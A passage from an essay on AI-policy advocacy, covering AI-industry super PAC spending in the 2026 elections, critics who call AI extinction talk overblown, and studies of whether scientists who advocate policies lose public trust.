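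Sledge (2026) tracked the spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for the news site The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises his figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. The spending on Bores was more than 500 times the $40,000 that AISafety.info's team was trying to raise. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. If the allegation is right, voters couldn't easily find out who was trying to persuade them.

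Bores lost, but he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost too. We can't learn much from either result about whether the money changed anyone's mind, because the networks chose which races to enter and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without their spending.

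Other campaigners think both the enthusiasts and the worriers exaggerate what AI can do. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in *The AI Con* (2025). Adam Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Atlantic and wrote that they are earnest and not grifters but "just wrong". He later discussed the book with Karpf in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. The title's autocomplete joke is a good one but a weak reply to the book.

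These critics rely on articles and podcasts more than marches, but some have large audiences. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The editors would need to show that extinction is extremely unlikely, which is harder than showing that it is hypothetical.

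The critics also argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem very powerful. That may be true of some companies' publicity. But investors would have little reason to spend millions opposing politicians who want to regulate AI if they thought fear was good for business.

### Whether advocacy costs the speaker trust

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes several roles that experts can play in politics. An issue advocate argues for one option, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and helps people choose. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate recommends one restaurant and the honest broker provides a guide to all the restaurants. An honest broker on AI would present Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty alongside licensing, audits, liability laws and doing nothing.

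Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts push for a policy while claiming only to report the science, but not to advocacy itself. By that standard, Yudkowsky and Soares behave better than a super PAC that conceals its donors or a writer who promises only to inform and then leaves out the critics.

John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether advocacy harms a scientist's credibility in a 2017 experiment with 1,235 Americans. Each person read one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only described research or its implications, and others urged people to act or recommended a policy. The scientist's credibility clearly fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on emissions from coal plants did not clearly lower it, and none of the posts reduced trust in climate scientists in general.

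So a scientist can probably recommend something without losing everyone's trust, but what he recommends may matter. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or found it an odd thing for a climate scientist to want. A ban on large-scale AI training, with air strikes as a last resort, could produce the same reaction. The experiment involved one post by a stranger, though, so it can't show what happens to someone who campaigns for twenty years.

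Taking sides in party politics seems to reduce trust more. In a study published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some Americans that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to ask for its articles about COVID-19 vaccines. The endorsement had little effect on anyone's opinion of the candidates. If AI campaigners back a candidate, people who dislike that candidate may stop listening to them about AI.

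In a survey of 68 countries published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues found that 52% of respondents thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. But someone can support this in general and still lose trust in a scientist who recommends a policy they hate.

None of these three studies was about AI, but the best-known advocates in that field also differ in how certain they sound. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, who used to help decide which AI safety groups received grants, once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of more conventional organisations. MIRI answered "moral clarity". He describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused. Certainty may well attract donors and volunteers, but it makes a mistake more damaging to an advocate's credibility. Yudkowsky's critics still bring up 2008, whereas someone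 who gives a 20% chance of disaster can be wrong about a date and keep most of her credibility.
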